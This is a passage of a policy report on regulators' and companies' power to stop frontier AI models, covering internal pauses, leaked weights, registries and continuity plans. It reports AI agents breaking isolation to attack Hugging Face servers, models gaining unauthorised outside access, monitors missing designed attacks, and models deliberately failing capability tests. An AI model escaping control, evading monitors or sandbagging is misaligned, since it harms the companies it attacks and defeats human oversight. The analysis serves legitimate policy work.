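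### Inside the company

A model that no customer can use may still be writing code, running experiments or training its successor. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that rules on releases therefore miss some of the most serious risks.

OpenAI's accident in July 2026 began in an internal test. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they had made, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Until then, even a regulator with every power in the FRONTIER Act would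 not have known whom to send an order to.

OpenAI later paused some training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August, while smaller runs, evaluations and product work continued. Under new rules, automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it is an easy claim to make in hindsight.

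The hour starts only when a monitor detects something. Tests of Anthropic's monitoring of its own models, described by Axios, ran 40 specially designed attacks ten times each. The monitoring caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Those attacks were presumably harder to spot than most real misbehaviour, but a model trying to sabotage its developer would also choose attacks that are hard to spot.

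Both companies use AI models to watch other AI models, so an order to switch off every internal model could switch off the monitors too. An internal stop order should list the systems that must stay on, as a reactor's cooling must after a shutdown. The order also cannot undo research that a model has already finished, or the help it has already given in training a successor.

Outsiders may never learn of an internal pause. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had rolled back some training in February and frozen part of its training system in April. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. Companies still pause sometimes, but a regulator could not count on them to do so.

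### Published or stolen weights

Once other people hold a model's weights, the developer can stop only its own copies. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) states that a developer that releases or leaks its weights cannot decommission what others build with them.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte. Copying that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. Anthropic took longer than that to switch off Fable after receiving the Commerce Department's letter. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but a cluster of a few can run it.

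Even a cooperative holder cannot prove that it has deleted every copy. Developers make many copies during ordinary training, on different machines and at different stages. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

Publication also weakens the government's legal position. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* explains that software available to the public without restrictions generally falls outside the main US export rules. The tool officials used in June would therefore probably not cover published weights.

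*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives a slightly more hopeful assessment. Running a large open model for many users still takes expensive chips, usually in big data centres, and officials can approach the owners. Shutting down the large clusters could greatly reduce the number of copies running. It would do less against a danger that needs only one copy, such as help with a biological weapon. Networks that spread the work over many people's computers would remove even this control.

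*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests that cloud, financial and online-work services verify their customers' identities, so that a rogue model cannot easily rent computers or earn money. The Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024 that AI chips should work only with valid authorisation. If the licences expired, computing would stop unless someone renewed them. This would not affect chips already sold without the mechanism. The most effective time to act is before the weights leave the developer's systems, so the developer's security matters more here than the speed of any order.

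### What officials would need to know beforehand

Few laws give a regulator either the power to stop a model or the information to do it well. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company frameworks and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three of these, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a running system. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency require a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, but it has not set up a dedicated institution to handle such requests.

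A regulator would first need a list of the places where each model runs, just as the FAA can start from a register of aircraft and their owners. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, according to Barnett, so a register of clusters looks feasible, though it would miss smuggled chips. New York's RAISE Act provides for a published list of large frontier developers, and the EU has a public database of high-risk systems, but neither would show which servers hold a copy of a given model.

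Officials also need to know which versions are live and how long each takes to switch off. Under its 2022 internal standard, Microsoft already asks its teams for something similar: a plan for rolling a system back, support for turning features off, and the time each step takes to reach every endpoint. A regulator could ask every large developer for the same figures.

Reporting laws help only after something has gone wrong. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Starting in January 2027, New York will give them 72 hours. Both require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law specifies what the recipient of a report should do next.

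Shutdown rehearsal gets the least attention. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile* only advises developers to consider preparing emergency shutdown procedures. Gruetzemacher (2026) notes that very little work addresses what to do once an AI system is operating outside human control. The AI Kill Switch Act's duty to maintain a shutdown capability would be stronger if companies had to demonstrate that capability. Reactor operators practise emergencies in simulators, and a developer could practise a shutdown on a small share of its traffic at a quiet hour, with its cloud partners taking part.

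Perez reports that nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of 1,213 reported AI incidents. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was usually legal authority, but for agents and systems that did physical harm it was mostly technical capacity. Two language models did most of the classification, and a database of things that went wrong will contain few successful stops, so the 80 per cent figure is weak evidence about AI systems in general. The finding about agents is also tentative, but it suggests that a new legal power alone would not be enough to stop them.

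### Who loses the service

A stop order may cut off a hospital, a water company or a team defending a network from a model at the same moment as every other user. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) recommends a backup system that can switch to another model. Switching helps if the fault is particular to the first model, but if rival models share it, the customer will still have the same problem, perhaps with weaker safeguards.

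Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service without the stopped AI, enough to triage patients or authorise payments. American continuity rules for these sectors cover emergencies and recovery, but none requires the ability to work without AI. Maintaining that ability would take considerable effort, because staff who no longer do a task by hand tend to forget how. But a hospital needs such a plan even without stop orders, because a cyberattack or a failed update can also take a model offline.

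Partial orders can reduce the damage. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over their Autosteer feature by sending a software update, without taking any off the road. The intermediate steps in the AI Kill Switch Act, such as disabling one of a model's abilities, would work similarly. The June order also ended in stages, with approved organisations getting Mythos 5 back before the public got Fable.

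Suppose a model has 10,000 business customers, of which 200 run hospitals or water supplies. If the danger is that criminals will misuse the model, an order that exempts those 200 removes at least 98 per cent of the risk, assuming misuse is no more common among them. But if the model itself is misbehaving while it controls equipment, those 200 may be the most dangerous places to leave it running. They would need to switch to manual control first, then lose access to the model on a short timetable. Whom to exempt therefore depends on the hazard, which is another reason for an order to state it.

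Courts can also block broad orders. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month suspension of deepwater drilling. A judge blocked it, objecting that the department had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The department issued a second order with the same effect, and an appeals court held that this was not contempt. By then rigs had begun to leave the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

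### Is a model enough like a reactor or an aircraft?

Engineers can measure a crack in a nozzle, but they have no agreed way to measure how unsafe an AI model is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the companies' thresholds often relied on words like "severe" rather than anything measurable. This would be a serious problem for a regulator that wanted to rank models by safety, but a stop order needs only evidence of a particular hazard. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX because two crashes looked alike, and the NRC shut Peach Bottom because its operators were asleep. AI agents breaking out of a test are just as observable. This argument is weaker when the hazard is a model's dangerous knowledge, because the evidence is a test result whose meaning experts may dispute.

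Critics can also point out that developers, unlike mechanics replacing a broken part, often cannot find what in a model causes a behaviour, let alone remove it. Aviation regulators have faced a milder version of this problem. In January 2013 the FAA grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents, and it let the aircraft return once airlines had modified the battery system, without waiting for the accident investigation to end. An AI company could likewise remove a model's access to certain tools, or go back to an earlier version, before it understood the fault. But Perez cites experiments in which models deliberately failed tests of their abilities, so a good test result after a repair is weaker evidence for a model than for a battery. Release conditions should therefore depend more on limits outside the model than on how it behaves in tests.

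Rivals abroad are a harder problem. If a Chinese model can do the same dangerous thing, stopping the American one may hurt defenders more than attackers. Barnett also argues that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, and that lasting restraint needs international verification. The best reply is that most emergency orders would be temporary. Stopping one model for three weeks makes little difference in a race that lasts years, and if the model is attacking other companies' servers, what foreign models can do hardly matters. If the dangerous capability is already available elsewhere, though, the objection is mostly right, and officials should compare the models before they act.

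The last difference is that the danger may come before any visible accident. A more capable model could recognise which misbehaviour its developer would catch and avoid only that, so a year without incidents would not be reassuring. Nuclear regulators need not wait for an accident. In 1979 the NRC shut reactors over an arithmetical error in earthquake calculations. AI companies have also had near misses. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). A regulator that required such reviews would have had grounds to ask questions months earlier.

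This does not help if the first clear sign of danger comes after someone has trained and copied a dangerous model. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, concludes that preventing the training of such a model would be far easier than containing it. He also admits that nobody knows how to predict a model's abilities before training. A regulator that followed his advice would have to stop some training runs that would have been harmless.
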